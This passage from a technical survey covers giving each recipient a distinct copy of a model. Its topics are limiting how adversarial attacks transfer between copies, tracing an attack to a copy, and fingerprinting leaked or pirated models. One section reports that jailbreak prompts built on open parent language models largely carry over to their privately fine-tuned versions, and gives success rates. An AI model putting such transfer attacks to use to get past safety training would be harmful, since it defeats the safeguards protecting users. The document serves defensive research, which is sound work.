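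Even evidence that no one has tampered with may not reveal what the attacker knew or wanted. *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) describes an attacker by their knowledge, capability and objective. It proves that, for linear models, if any two of these are fixed, any given attack is optimal for some choice of the third. With the four-pixel stop-sign classifier, for example, someone who had the sign of every weight backwards and wanted to raise the score would have made the same changes as the attacker who wanted to lower it.

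Tracing an attack to a copy may still be possible despite this result, because the investigator only has to choose among 1,000 candidates, which the vendor can deliberately make different. Guesses about the attacker can also still be useful. When Choi and colleagues trained defences against the attackers they had inferred, they got roughly 90–100% of the improvement they would have got from knowing the real ones.

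The party claiming ownership of a model can also be the attacker. *FIT-Print* (2025) defines a false claim attack, in which a dishonest developer registers test inputs chosen so that somebody else's independently trained model $M_I$ also passes the ownership test, $\mathrm{Verify}(M_I) = 1$. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) reports that all existing ownership schemes were vulnerable to false claims. The accuser in that attack needed data resembling the suspect model's training data, so models trained on rare or private data may be harder to claim falsely.

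A vendor that gives each recipient a different copy could easily frame one of them. If it keeps recipient 412's copy on its servers, it can post that file and accuse the recipient. An employee or an intruder could post the file too, which would make recipient 412 look responsible. Innocent recipients may also match the evidence by chance, so the vendor needs to know how often its test gives a false match.

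### Six defender goals

The vendor of the traffic-sign classifier might want any of the following:

| Defender's goal | The vendor succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Keep the weights secret | No recipient can read the weights or recover usable ones |
| Make each copy robust | No permitted change to an input makes copy $i$ give a wrong output, for any $i$ |
| Limit transfer across copies | Inputs that fool copy $i$ rarely fool copy $j$ |
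| Trace an attack | An investigator with the altered input can name the copy that the attacker used |
| Trace a leaked file | An investigator with the leaked model can name the recipient, even if the leaker has modified it |
| Prove ownership | A test identifies models derived from the vendor's and clears independent ones |

*Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) formalizes the last goal. The owner has secret test inputs $x^\star$, each with an expected answer $y^\star$. Every pirated version $P'$ that still performs well should give $P'(x^\star) = y^\star$, and every independently trained model $I$ should give $I(x^\star) \neq y^\star$. No real test achieves this perfectly, so *TRACE* requires a false-positive rate that is fixed in advance and that nobody without the secret keys can raise. It also requires that the watermark not reduce the agent's performance,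 because otherwise the developer wouldn't use it.

Oesch and colleagues list somewhat different goals, including approving updates and recovering after a device is compromised. They stress that such goals are independent. Perfect protection of the weights, for instance, doesn't stop an altered image from fooling a model, and the malicious buyer in Zhang and colleagues' set-up finds such images through queries alone.

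Robustness doesn't limit transfer either. If the vendor hardens one classifier and ships it to 1,000 recipients, an attacker may need far longer to find a sign that fools it, but that sign will work on all 1,000 copies. In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, a model trained on adversarial examples blocked none of the attacks built on one device and tried on another.

The dotted sign shows the opposite case. It fools only the attacker's copy, copy 412, so transfer is as low as possible even though that copy isn't robust.

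Fang and colleagues call tracing an attack a stronger form of watermarking, because the investigator needs only an adversarial example and not the stolen model. But being able to trace an attack doesn't mean the vendor can also trace a leaked file. Each of their copies combines a shared classifier with an extra network of its own. A recipient who could read the weights could delete that network before posting the file, as with the extra component $R_i$ described earlier. If the vendor instead makes copies by reordering and rescaling neurons, it can tell the unmodified files apart, but it can't tell which copy someone used to build an adversarial sign.

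Proving ownership may not identify the leaker, because an ownership watermark is the same in every copy. To identify the leaker, the vendor needs a different fingerprint in each recipient's copy. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes such fingerprints as a way to track unauthorised redistribution of image generators.

Lukas and colleagues argue that a defence that withstands a well-informed attacker also withstands a less informed one, because the well-informed attacker could ignore their extra knowledge and do whatever the other does. This shortcut works only if both attackers have the same goal. For example, a watermark that survives every removal attempt by someone with full access to the weights may still do nothing to stop that person from altering a road sign so that the model misreads it.

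### What a defender may have to work with

After an incident, what the vendor can establish depends on what it kept and what it can get hold of:

| The defender has | This makes it possible to |
|---|---|
| All distributed copies and their secrets | Measure transfer before release, and compare later evidence with each copy |
| The attack input | Trace an attack, if the defender also has the candidate copies |
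| The unaltered original | Isolate what the attacker changed, which makes tracing an attack easier |
| Query access to a suspect model | Prove ownership, and trace a leaked file if its fingerprint affects the outputs |
| The suspect model's weights | Prove ownership and trace a leaked file, including by marks that don't affect the outputs |

Secrecy and robustness are missing from the right-hand column because the vendor has to build them in before shipping.

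The investigator in Fang and colleagues' set-up can read every distributed copy, including its extra network, and runs the defaced sign through all of them. An investigator who has the copies can also practise by attacking them. In *Sitatapatra*, the researchers attacked their own models to produce 5,000 adversarial images, trained a separate classifier to recognise which model each image came from, and tested it on 10,000 new images.

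Storing the copies can take little space. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, each independently trained copy took about 78 megabytes, so 1,000 would take 78 gigabytes. Their best method for modifying a single original needed only about 2 kilobytes of secret settings per copy, or 2 megabytes for all 1,000. But a thief who stole those settings could reconstruct what makes every copy different. A vendor can remove that risk by deleting the settings, but if it also keeps no copies, it will have nothing to compare with a sign found later.

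Cheng and colleagues developed one tracing method for investigators who have both the adversarial example and the original image, and another for those who have only the adversarial example. *Identification of Collusive Adversaries from a Single Adversarial Example* (Hu, Cheng and Dou, 2024), a student project, explains why the original helps. Subtracting it from the adversarial example leaves only the attacker's changes. If the vendor has made each copy of the model ignore a different set of pixels, an attacker has little reason to change the pixels that their own copy ignores, so the investigator can look for the copy whose ignored pixels changed least.

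An investigator examining an altered stop sign knows what the sign normally looks like, but probably doesn't have the exact image the attacker started from. They may also have only a photograph of weathered stickers, not the digital pattern. Experiments that supply both exact images are therefore likely to give better results than an investigator at the roadside could expect.

A pirate who rents out a stolen model usually keeps the file on their own server, so the vendor can only query it. Hu and colleagues warn in *VeriDIP* that the pirate may notice an ownership test and refuse to answer or give random answers. One earlier method that they criticise made 1,500 queries for each data point it used. They add that an outside agency may run the test, and that giving the agency training data or weights creates new risks. Their own method exposed fewer than five training images to prove ownership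 of image classifiers, but dozens of records for models trained on tabular data.

A test may also stop working once it becomes public. *FedRight* uses adversarial examples to recognise a model and relies on the thief not knowing them. A thief who learned them could train the stolen model to answer those inputs differently. The vendor therefore needs spare tests if it expects to make more than one accusation.

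Querying a suspect model can sometimes help a defender get its weights. *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (2024) deals with several data owners who train a model together, some of whom jointly leak it. The investigator queries the suspect model to identify at least one leaker, then uses that result to request the full weights. Fingerprints in the weights can hold more information than the answers to queries, so the investigator uses them to try to identify the other leakers.

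This plan requires a known suspect and someone who can make that suspect hand over the weights. Oesch and colleagues point out that watermarks and fingerprints can't prevent private use of a stolen model. If someone runs copy 412 on a home computer and tells nobody, the vendor has no altered sign to examine and no model to query.

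## How far an attack built on one copy works on others

If all 1,000 recipients have identical copies of the traffic-sign classifier, any digital image that fools copy 412 also fools the other 999. A vendor can reduce how often attacks transfer by making the copies compute slightly different functions. How much that helps depends on how the vendor makes them differ, and on whether the attacker can only query copy 412 or can also read its weights.

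### Training each copy separately

The most direct way to get different copies is to train each from scratch on the same data, with different random choices such as the order of the training images. The copies then classify most ordinary signs the same way, but their boundaries between classes differ slightly.

Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, tested attacks built by someone who has the weights of the factory model. On handwritten digits, small photographs and German traffic signs, these attacks had a 7% to 17% chance of fooling a newly trained model. When an attack succeeded, the new model's wrong answer tended to be unpredictable, even if the attacker had aimed for a particular one. Song and colleagues therefore proposed that each car train several new models of its own while its computer is idle, take a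 majority vote among them, and treat strong disagreement as a sign of an attack. Starting from a randomly altered version of the factory model made training up to four times faster.

The new models stay secret only if nobody opens the car's computer. Song and colleagues exclude attackers who do, reasoning that someone with physical access to the victim's car would have more direct ways to do harm.

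A vendor that trains all the copies itself needs a lot of computing time. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the scenario of a seller with one malicious buyer, took about 3,800 seconds to train one small image classifier on a single graphics processor. At that rate, 1,000 copies would take 44 days.

### Adding a secret component to the original

Zhang and colleagues use a method they call parameter rewriting to turn one trained classifier into many copies without further training. Each copy computes the original classifier's class scores, adds a second list of scores from a secret component that depends on the copy's seed, and rescales the total, as in the earlier formula.

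The secret component can consist of attractors, artificial bumps and holes in the scores that draw the attacker's search towards them. In the more effective of two versions, the component holds several secret patterns for each class. It multiplies the image by a pattern, pixel by pixel, and adds up the results to get one number. The closer that number is to the nearest mark on an evenly spaced scale, the more the component adds to the class's score.

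If a class has only one pattern and the marks are 0.1 apart, a number 0.01 away from a mark gets an extra score of 0.8, and a number halfway between two marks gets 0. A tiny change to the image can swing the extra score, so an attacker trying to lower the score for "stop" will tend to exploit these swings before reaching the original classifier's boundary. Another copy has different patterns, so the same change has little effect on it. Zhang and colleagues found that the gradients of two copies with such attractors pointed in almost unrelated directions, whereas the gradients of two separately trained copies were fairly similar.

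The other kind of secret component needs no patterns, because it reuses the original's own scores in a different order:

$$M_i(x) = \frac{M(x) + \alpha\,\pi_i(M(x))}{\lVert M(x) + \alpha\,\pi_i(M(x)) \rVert_1}.$$

Here $\pi_i$ is a permutation that reorders the class scores in a way that depends on seed $i$, and $\alpha$ is the weight given to the reordered scores. Each class's new score is its original score plus $\alpha$ times the score that $\pi_i$ moves into its position.

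Take a classifier with four classes and $\alpha = 0.8$, the value Zhang and colleagues used for one of their datasets. The original gives an ordinary stop sign 0.90 for "stop", 0.06 for "yield", 0.03 for "speed limit" and 0.01 for "no entry". The malicious recipient alters the sign so that these scores become 0.70, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.26. Copies 412 and 17 have different partners, and add up the scores like this:

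| Class | Original's score | Partner in copy 412 | Total in copy 412 | Partner in copy 17 | Total in copy 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.70 | Yield | 0.716 | No entry | **0.908** |
| Yield | 0.02 | Speed limit | 0.036 | Stop | 0.580 |
| Speed limit | 0.02 | No entry | 0.228 | Yield | 0.036 |
| No entry | 0.26 | Stop | **0.820** | Speed limit | 0.276 |

Each column of totals adds up to 1.8, so dividing by 1.8 restores a sum of 1 without changing which class is highest. Copy 412 classifies the altered sign as "no entry" because it adds most of the large "stop" score to "no entry". Copy 17 adds it to "yield" instead, and the small rise in "no entry" raises the total for "stop", so the attack fails. It would also fail on the original classifier, where "stop" still leads by 0.70 to 0.26.

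With the unaltered sign, both copies answer "stop", and a short calculation shows when this is certain to happen. Suppose the original gives some class a score of $p$. That class's total in any copy is at least $p$. The other classes share the remaining $1-p$, and only one of them can have the leading class as its partner, so no rival's total can exceed $(1-p) + 0.8p$. The leading class stays ahead in every possible copy if

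$$p > (1-p) + 0.8p, \quad \text{that is, if } p > \tfrac{5}{6}.$$

Classifiers usually give ordinary images a leading score well above that, so rewriting rarely changes the answer.

Four classes allow only 24 permutations, one of which changes nothing, so the vendor in this toy example couldn't give each of 1,000 recipients a different one. The 43 classes of German traffic signs allow far more than a vendor would need. A vendor with few classes can add dummy classes.

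### How often the attacks carried over

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on the German signs and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. All images were 32 pixels square. Both methods reduced accuracy slightly. On the signs, accuracy fell from 95.8% for the original classifier to 95.3% for copies with attractors and 95.1% for copies with permutations. On the photographs, it fell from 96.3% to 94.5% and 94.0%, respectively.

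The researchers ran three attacks that use only the copy's top answer: the boundary attack, HopSkipJump and GeoDA. The boundary attack starts from a heavily distorted image the copy already gets wrong and reduces the distortion while the answer stays wrong. The table gives the replication rate, the percentage of images fooling the attacker's copy that also fooled another copy.

| How the copies differ | Photos, boundary | Photos, HopSkipJump | Photos, GeoDA | Signs, boundary | Signs, HopSkipJump | Signs, GeoDA |
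|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 5.5 | 5.8 | 27.0 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Permutation | 22.7 | 34.0 | 20.5 | 7.9 | 19.8 | 12.1 |
| Attractors | 3.7 | 2.5 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| Attractors and separate training | 3.7 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

The paper's headline comparison is for HopSkipJump attacks on traffic signs, where 0.5% transferred between copies with attractors and 6.5% between separately trained copies (7.0% in the detailed results). No other comparison in the paper favors attractors as much. Under GeoDA, attractors did slightly worse on signs than separate training. Permutation, which takes almost no compute, did worse than separate training in five of the six tests.

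At a 0.5% rate, a sign that fools copy 412 would fool about five of the other 999 copies. At 6.5%, it would fool about 65. Combining attractors with separate training would reduce the number to one.

These figures are averages, and the calculation assumes that the measured rate holds for every pair of copies and for whichever sign the attacker chooses. Suppose one altered sign in 200 fools every copy and the other 199 fool only copy 412. The average rate would still be 0.5%, but an attacker who found that one sign would fool the whole fleet. The calculation also assumes that results for small digital images, shown to both copies in identical form, carry over to painted metal signs seen through a windscreen.

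### When the recipient can open the file

All three attacks worked using only queries. A recipient who can read the file can separate the original classifier from the secret component and design a sign to fool the original.

The permutation example shows how well this could work. If the original gives an answer a score above 5/6, every copy will give the same answer, whether it is right or wrong. So if the attacker finds an alteration that makes the original classify a stop sign as "no entry" with a score of 0.9, every copy will also classify it as "no entry", whatever its permutation, and the attacker won't need to know any of the seeds.

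Attractors have a similar weakness. The original's scores and the extra scores from the secret component both lie between 0 and 1. If the original gives "no entry" 0.99, another class can win only if the secret component scores it higher than "no entry" by nearly 1. The copies stay accurate because the original's scores outweigh the secret component's when the original is confident, and they would also do so when it is confidently wrong.

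Zhang and colleagues didn't test an attacker who strips out the component. In their one white-box experiment, the attacker had the weights of several copies and averaged the copies' outputs, with the attractors still in place. The attack used DeepFool, which looks for the smallest input change that alters a model's answer, not for the confident errors that would matter most here. The 0.5% figure is therefore evidence about recipients who can't access their copies' weights. For those who can, the protection is likely to be much weaker, but nobody has measured by how much.

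### Spreading the differences through the weights

A vendor who expects recipients to read the model file has to avoid putting the defence in a separate component that they can delete. Zhang and colleagues designed a defence called VeilNN for this situation in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (October 2026). They assume that the attacker has unpacked the app on one device and has full access to the model inside.

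VeilNN makes each copy in several steps. It first inserts groups of extra neurons whose effects cancel out. For example, two new neurons might compute the same value, which the next layer multiplies by 2 and by −2. A recipient could find such groups and remove them, so VeilNN then disturbs the weights until the cancellation is no longer exact. To do this, it writes a layer's weights as

$$W = U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T},$$

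where $U$ and $V$ act like rotations and $\Sigma$ is a list of stretching factors, and changes each stretching factor by a random amount. It also rearranges the layers by splitting some, merging others and inserting new ones that pass their input through unchanged.

The inserted neurons and rearranged layers are designed not to change the model's outputs. They may make the original harder to reconstruct, but any protection against altered signs has to come from the disturbed weights.

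The mathematical argument for that protection is thin. Zhang and colleagues say that an attack's chance of carrying over is limited by how closely the best attacks on two copies line up, which they measure as

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_1^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_2^2)}}.$$

A value of 1 means they line up perfectly. The derivation assumes small changes to the stretching factors, but if no factor changes by more than 10%, $\cos\theta$ can't fall below 0.98. By this formula, small changes would hardly help, so the case for VeilNN depends on its experiments.

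In those experiments, which used several kinds of image classifier, the researchers built attacks on one copy and tried them on others. At the recommended strength, VeilNN blocked 49.19% of attacks on average, so about half still worked on other devices. The share blocked ranged from 43.74% for PGD, which repeats Goodfellow and colleagues' gradient step many times, to 57.71% for the single-step version. The highest share blocked in any setting was 81.19%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by an average of 3.29%.

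According to the abstract, VeilNN improves on existing defences by more than 33.16%, which is true of most of the alternatives tested. Training on adversarial examples blocked nothing, and adding noise to the weights also did poorly. But retraining the model for each device came fairly close, so VeilNN's main advantage over retraining is that it takes little computation. As the researchers increased the size of the permitted change, VeilNN's blocking rate fell from 56.92% to 35.29% and retraining's from 44.29% to 29.83%.

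The attacker's access to the weights doesn't fully explain why attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time with attractors and roughly 50% with VeilNN. HopSkipJump uses only queries, yet its attacks carried over to other VeilNN copies about 49% of the time. Attacks on separately trained copies succeeded 5–8% of the time on traffic signs in the attractor paper, but 56–70% of the time in the VeilNN comparison. Song and colleagues' attacker had the weights of the factory model and still succeeded only 7–17% of the time. The size of the changes probably explains part of the difference. An attack that looks for the smallest workable change barely crosses the boundary of the attacker's own copy, so a slightly different boundary can undo it, whereas PGD can use all the change it is allowed. The networks and datasets also differed. No one has compared VeilNN and attractors under the same attack, so VeilNN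 may well be no worse.

With VeilNN, an attacker can still do anything they like with the copy they opened, including posting it online. If the original model leaks, attacks built on it succeed 80.03% of the time, so a vendor has to guard the original at least as carefully as before. The published tests cover only image classifiers.

Largely the same team published a companion defence called BMO that month, in *Mind Your Boundaries*. BMO treats each row of a layer's weights as an arrow with a length and a direction, and adds noise only to the direction. For example, the row (3, 4) has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). If noise changes the 0.8 to 1.0, BMO rescales the result to length 5, which gives roughly (2.57, 4.29). Zhang and colleagues reason that the lengths matter most for keeping ordinary answers right, while the directions shape the boundaries that attacks exploit. In one test,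 adding noise to the directions blocked 44.98% of attacks on average, compared with 12.54% for the lengths.

BMO's headline blocking rate of 68.68%, or 60.98% at the recommended noise levels, isn't directly comparable with VeilNN's 49.19%. The BMO experiments counted an attack as successful only if it produced the specific wrong answer the attacker chose, whereas the VeilNN experiments counted any wrong answer. If an attacker alters a sign to read "speed limit 45" and another car misreads it as "yield", the attack counts as blocked in the BMO experiments but successful in VeilNN's. The BMO comparison with other defences also omits retraining, the strongest rival in the VeilNN paper. If the attacker has the original model, BMO blocks at most 45.99% of attacks, even at the highest noise level tested.

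### From a phone model to the server model

Some vendors keep their best model on a server and publish a smaller version for phones. They often make the smaller model directly from the larger one. A recipient then has white-box access to the phone model and black-box access to the more valuable server model.

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, examined 19 pairs of server and phone models. They measured how often an attacker could fool the server model with at most 4,000 queries per image, with and without help from the phone model. These are some of the results for small photographs:

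| Phone model available to the attacker | Images that fooled the server model | Average queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 3,047 |
| The server model with its weights rounded to 8 bits | 100% | 14 |
| The server model with about half its connections removed | 100% | 15 |
| Same architecture, trained separately | 82% | 864 |
| Different architecture (NASNet), trained separately | 67% | 1,486 |

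The average of 3,047 appears to count every failed attempt as 4,000 queries. If so, the successful attempts without a phone model took about 600 queries each, and the reduction to 14 is smaller than it looks. This way of counting doesn't affect the rise in the success rate from 28% to 100%.

For the two compressed models, images built with PGD on the phone model alone reduced the server model's accuracy as much as images built on the server model itself. Rounding weights and removing connections make a model smaller but barely move the boundaries between classes. These are the cheapest ways to make a phone model, but they also reveal the most about the server model. A phone model with a different architecture, trained from scratch, reveals much less, but it costs more to make and may be less accurate.

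Hong and colleagues also tried two commercial services. Amazon's SageMaker Edge produced phone models that were functionally identical to the server versions, so attacks succeeded almost every time with fewer than 20 queries. The phone model from Google's AutoML was little help. The query attack fooled the server model on 20% of images with it and 23% without it. One reason was that Google supplied the phone model in TensorFlow Lite, so the researchers had to approximate its gradients with a surrogate. Zhou and colleagues' conversion method has since removed that obstacle for most such models. Another reason, which still applies, is that rounding can erase very small changes to an image when a server accepts only whole-number pixel values.

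As a defence, Hong and colleagues trained the phone model further so that it would respond less like the server model. Attacks built on the phone model then worked on the server model 50–80% less often, and an attacker needed two to ten times as many queries. The team says this reduces the added risk, but expects that eliminating it will take more research.

### Open parents and private language models

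With language models, the copy that anyone can read is often the parent model. The attacker in *One Leak Away* can read the open parent but can neither read nor query the private model that a company fine-tuned from it.

In December 2025, Tan and colleagues reported that a parent model's weaknesses largely survive fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each of eight open chat models on five ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and programming, and tested jailbreak prompts built with access to the parent. A prompt counted as a success only if it worked on both the parent and the fine-tuned version. Average success rates ranged from 62.6% for versions of one Llama 2 model to 89.0% for versions of a DeepSeek model. Without a jailbreak, the fine-tuned models refused almost all of the same harmful requests, so fine-tuning hadn't destroyed their safety training.

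Some of this success is not due to descent, since prompts built on one open model often worked more than 60% of the time on versions of a different one. But they usually worked best on the parent's own descendants, which is evidence that the weakness is inherited. Most of the models had 7 or 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. For two models with 70 billion weights, the success rates were between 52% and 64%, but the researchers fine-tuned those with a lighter method that freezes the parent's weights and trains a small add-on. It is unknown how much full fine-tuning would change the rates at that size.

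*Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports a similar result for models that take both images and text. Attacks built on an open parent model from the Qwen2-VL family carried over to its fine-tuned versions more than 86.5% of the time, including versions fine-tuned specifically for safety. A standard gradient attack on images rarely carried over to fine-tuned versions. Tan and colleagues saw the same pattern, with one well-known older method reaching only 9.4% to 39.6% in their setting. A company that tests its private model with standard attacks built on the parent could therefore wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had made it safe.

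Every attack still works after the reordering and rescaling described earlier are applied to a finished model. Tan and colleagues tested a defence in which the company secretly applies them to the parent before fine-tuning. The attacks' average success rate fell to between 18.2% and 31.2% for the four parents they tried. Rescaling can change the result of fine-tuning, because a training step of a given size changes a small weight proportionally more than a large one. Reordering alone shouldn't, because training treats the neurons alike in any order.

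### Measuring a whole fleet

Nearly all of these figures describe attacks built on one model and tried on one other. Oesch and colleagues propose testing the whole fleet instead. An evaluator would extract copies of the model from one or more captured devices, use them to build attacks, and measure how often the attacks succeed on devices not used to build them. The evaluator would then repeat the test with more captured devices and report the success rate for each number captured.

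Different weights don't guarantee different weaknesses, so it is worth testing directly whether an attack built on one model works on another. Researchers have trained sets of models to differ in their gradients or in the features they rely on, but the aim was to make the models stronger when voting together. It remains open whether such training protects a fleet in which each device runs only one of the models.

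The traffic-sign vendor could treat one randomly chosen copy as captured, then two, five and ten, and test the signs built from them on the remaining copies. The vendor should also report how many copies the most successful sign fools, since the attacker will use the best sign they have. Measuring this reliably takes far more copies than researchers have usually made. Zhang and colleagues' attractor experiments used ten rewritten copies of each base model. A sign that would fool a quarter of the fleet has about a 6% chance of fooling none of ten randomly chosen copies. To be 95% sure of catching a sign that fools 1% of the fleet, the vendor would have to try it on about 300 copies.

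Oesch and colleagues add that each copy still has to be reasonably robust by itself, because diversity doesn't protect a captured device from an attack designed for it. They also say the evaluation should include the cost of producing, checking and updating many different models. A vendor with 1,000 versions of a classifier has to check each one for a slightly different set of mistakes before each release. And if all the cars accept updates signed with the same key, an attacker who steals it can replace the classifier in every car, however different the copies are.

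## Tracing an attack to the copy it was built on

To make a sign that fools copy 412, an attacker repeatedly adjusts the design using that copy's gradients. The final design is often close to the copy's boundary between "stop" and some other class. Copy 17 has slightly different gradients and boundaries, so the same search on copy 17 would have produced a slightly different sign. An investigator who has both copies can check which one the alterations fit better.

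Some of this evidence exists even if nobody planted it. In *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*, Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues (2024) attacked four models that recognise people by their voices, then trained a classifier to identify which model each altered recording was made to fool. It was right 72.28% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The alterations also depend on the attack algorithm. In *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021) showed that one can tell which algorithm produced an adversarial example. A classifier trained to identify copies from one algorithm's attacks may therefore do worse when the attacker uses another.

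Copies of a single vendor's model tend to be more alike than separate models, so their natural traces are probably fainter. Two methods published in 2023 deal with this by building differences into the copies.

### Pixels that one copy ignores

Cheng and colleagues give each copy a secret mask, which is a list of pixel values that the copy sets to zero before processing the image. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, and their published code masks 100 of them by default. The masked values never reach the rest of the network, so the slope for each is exactly zero and an attacker has little reason to change them.

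An investigator who also has the original image can work out the attacker's change, $\delta$, and score each copy $j$ with

$$s_j = \frac{\sum_p M_{j,p}\,|\delta_p|}{\sum_p M_{j,p}},$$

where $M_{j,p}$ is 1 if copy $j$ ignores value $p$ and 0 otherwise. The score is the average size of the change over the values that copy $j$ ignores. The investigator accuses the copy with the lowest score.

Suppose an image has four pixels and the attacker changed them by 0.01, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.02. The vendor distributed three copies:

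| Copy | Mask | Changes to ignored pixels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | 1001 | 0.01 and 0.02 | **0.015** |
| 17 | 0110 | 0.20 and 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 230 | 1100 | 0.01 and 0.20 | 0.105 |

Copy 412 has the lowest score because the attacker barely changed the two pixels that don't affect that copy's output. Those changes aren't exactly zero because an attacker who can only query a copy has to estimate the slopes, and the estimates are noisy.

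The formula comes from the student project by Hu and colleagues, which Cheng advised. Cheng and colleagues' code adds up the changes instead of averaging them, which gives the same ranking when all masks are the same size. It also uses two further clues. First, it rules out any copy that still classifies the altered image correctly, since the attack must have worked on the copy the attacker used. In the student project, an attack built on one copy fooled another about 17% or 18% of the time. At that rate, this step alone would cut 1,000 candidates to fewer than 200. But it could wrongly rule out copy 412, the one the attacker used, if the investigator has only a photograph of a weathered sign that no longer fools that copy.

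The second clue is how badly wrong each remaining copy is. The code adds a multiple of the copy's loss, which is high when the copy gives the right answer a low score, so copies that are only slightly wrong look more suspicious. This is probably because these attacks stop as soon as they succeed, so they only just cross the boundary of the attacker's copy but may land well past the boundary of another copy they happen to fool.

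The vendor trains one classifier normally, then splits it into a "head" (the first few layers) and a "tail" (the rest), which is frozen and shared by all copies. For each recipient, the vendor draws a random mask and fine-tunes only the head on masked images. In ResNet18, one of the two architectures in the code, the head has roughly 150,000 of about 11 million weights, so the heads for 1,000 copies would fit in under a gigabyte. The vendor won't run out of masks, because there are far more ways to choose 100 values from 3,072 than it could ever use.

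The amount of computation fine-tuning takes depends on the settings. The code makes 10 passes through the training images per copy by default. The student project made 100, twice as many as it used to train the original classifier. It also masked about half of each image, which reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 91.88% to 89.72% for ResNet18 and from 91.01% to 80.85% for VGG16. A vendor could hardly accept the VGG16 loss. Masking 3% of the values should reduce accuracy much less.

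With 10 copies and one attacker, Hu and colleagues traced 91.0% to 97.4% of adversarial images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. They used two attacks that rely on the copy's scores but not its weights. Tracing worked better against SimBA, which tests one small change at a time, than against NES, which estimates slopes from random noise. Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to NES's noisier estimates, which lead it to change more of the pixels that the copy does not use. All the images they counted also fooled at least one other copy, so the test covered attacks that could harm someone else. But tracing is easier with fewer copies to choose from and with larger masks, which leave more pixels to examine, so these figures may be too optimistic for a vendor with 1,000 recipients and small masks.

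### Tracing without the original image

Without the original image, the investigator has nothing to subtract. For this case, Cheng and colleagues' code swaps the masks around. It runs the altered image through copy 412's network with copy 412's own mask, then with every other copy's mask, and records how confident the network is in its top answer each time. The first part of copy 412's score is

$$\frac{\text{confidence with its own mask}}{\text{total confidence over all masks}}.$$

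The code does the same for every copy and again treats the lowest score as the most suspicious. This makes sense if the attack ended just past copy 412's boundary, where that copy has low confidence in its answer. Changing the mask disturbs the input and often moves it away from the boundary, which raises the network's confidence.

As before, the code rules out copies that classify the input correctly and adds a multiple of the loss. Both steps require the correct label, which an investigator can tell by looking at, for example, a defaced stop sign.

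The loss term probably accounts for most of the difference between the copies' scores. The demonstration uses 50 copies, so the first part of the score is typically around 1/50, or 0.02, and can't vary much, while the loss term can vary by a few tenths. In practice, the investigator would mostly accuse whichever copy is least wrong. That is a reasonable guess if the attacker stopped at the first success, but a poor one if they kept going.

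### A trap beside the classifier

Fang and colleagues leave the image alone. They call the extra network in each of their copies a tracer, and copy $i$ computes

$$M_i(x) = C(x) + \alpha\,T_i(x),$$

where $C$ is the classifier that all copies share, $T_i$ is copy $i$'s tracer, and $\alpha$ sets how much the tracer counts. The tracer produces one number between −1 and 1 for each class. The classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is at most 0.15 in the main experiments, so the tracer seldom changes the answer for an ordinary image. At that setting, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on all three datasets.

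The tracer is meant to be the easiest part of the copy to attack, so an attacker looking for a small change that alters the answer should mainly exploit the tracer, which differs from copy to copy. The tracer also has to respond to the same kinds of image features as the classifier, so that attacks on one affect the other. Its boundaries shouldn't coincide with the classifier's, or the two would interfere.

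To get these properties, Fang and colleagues train one base tracer, $T_0$, in two ways at once. They show it each image twice, once with a tiny amount of random noise added, and train it to give very different outputs for the two versions, aiming for a 75-degree angle between the output vectors. They also train $T_0$ as half of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. The autoencoder training makes the tracer respond to the image's content without learning the categories "stop" and "yield".

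Tracing accuracy depends heavily on the angle the tracers are trained for. In one test with five copies, it was 31.8% at 15 degrees, 98.0% at 75 degrees and 95.0% at 90 degrees. When random networks replaced the trained tracers, accuracy ranged from 14.9% to 32.6%, not far from the 20% expected from guessing. So attaching a different network to each copy isn't enough, because the network also has to draw the attack towards it.

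Each recipient's tracer is $T_0$ with its outputs assigned to the classes in a different order. Any two orders may agree on at most one class. This allows up to $K(K-1)$ copies for $K$ classes, or 1,806 for the 43 German traffic signs and 90 for a dataset with ten classes. Fang and colleagues avoid this limit by also cutting the image into blocks and shuffling them differently for each tracer. With ten copies, this left tracing accuracy about the same.

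To trace an attack, the investigator runs the altered image through every copy. They take the class with the highest total as the attacker's wrong answer, $a$, and the runner-up as the right answer, $c$. They then accuse the copy with the largest difference

$$T_i(x')[a] - T_i(x')[c],$$

because that copy's tracer did most to push the answer from right to wrong.

For example, suppose the shared classifier gives an altered stop sign 0.50 for "stop", 0.47 for "no entry" and almost nothing for the other classes. With $\alpha = 0.15$, two copies respond like this:

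| | Copy 412 | Copy 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracer's number for "stop" | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Tracer's number for "no entry" | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Total for "stop" | 0.410 | 0.470 |
| Total for "no entry" | **0.575** | **0.485** |
| Difference between the tracer's numbers | **1.3** | 0.3 |

The tracers distinguish the two copies, even though both cars misread the sign. Copy 412's tracer pushed hard towards "no entry", as expected if the attacker had tuned the sign on that copy, whereas copy 17's happened to push slightly in the same direction.

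### From five copies to 1,000

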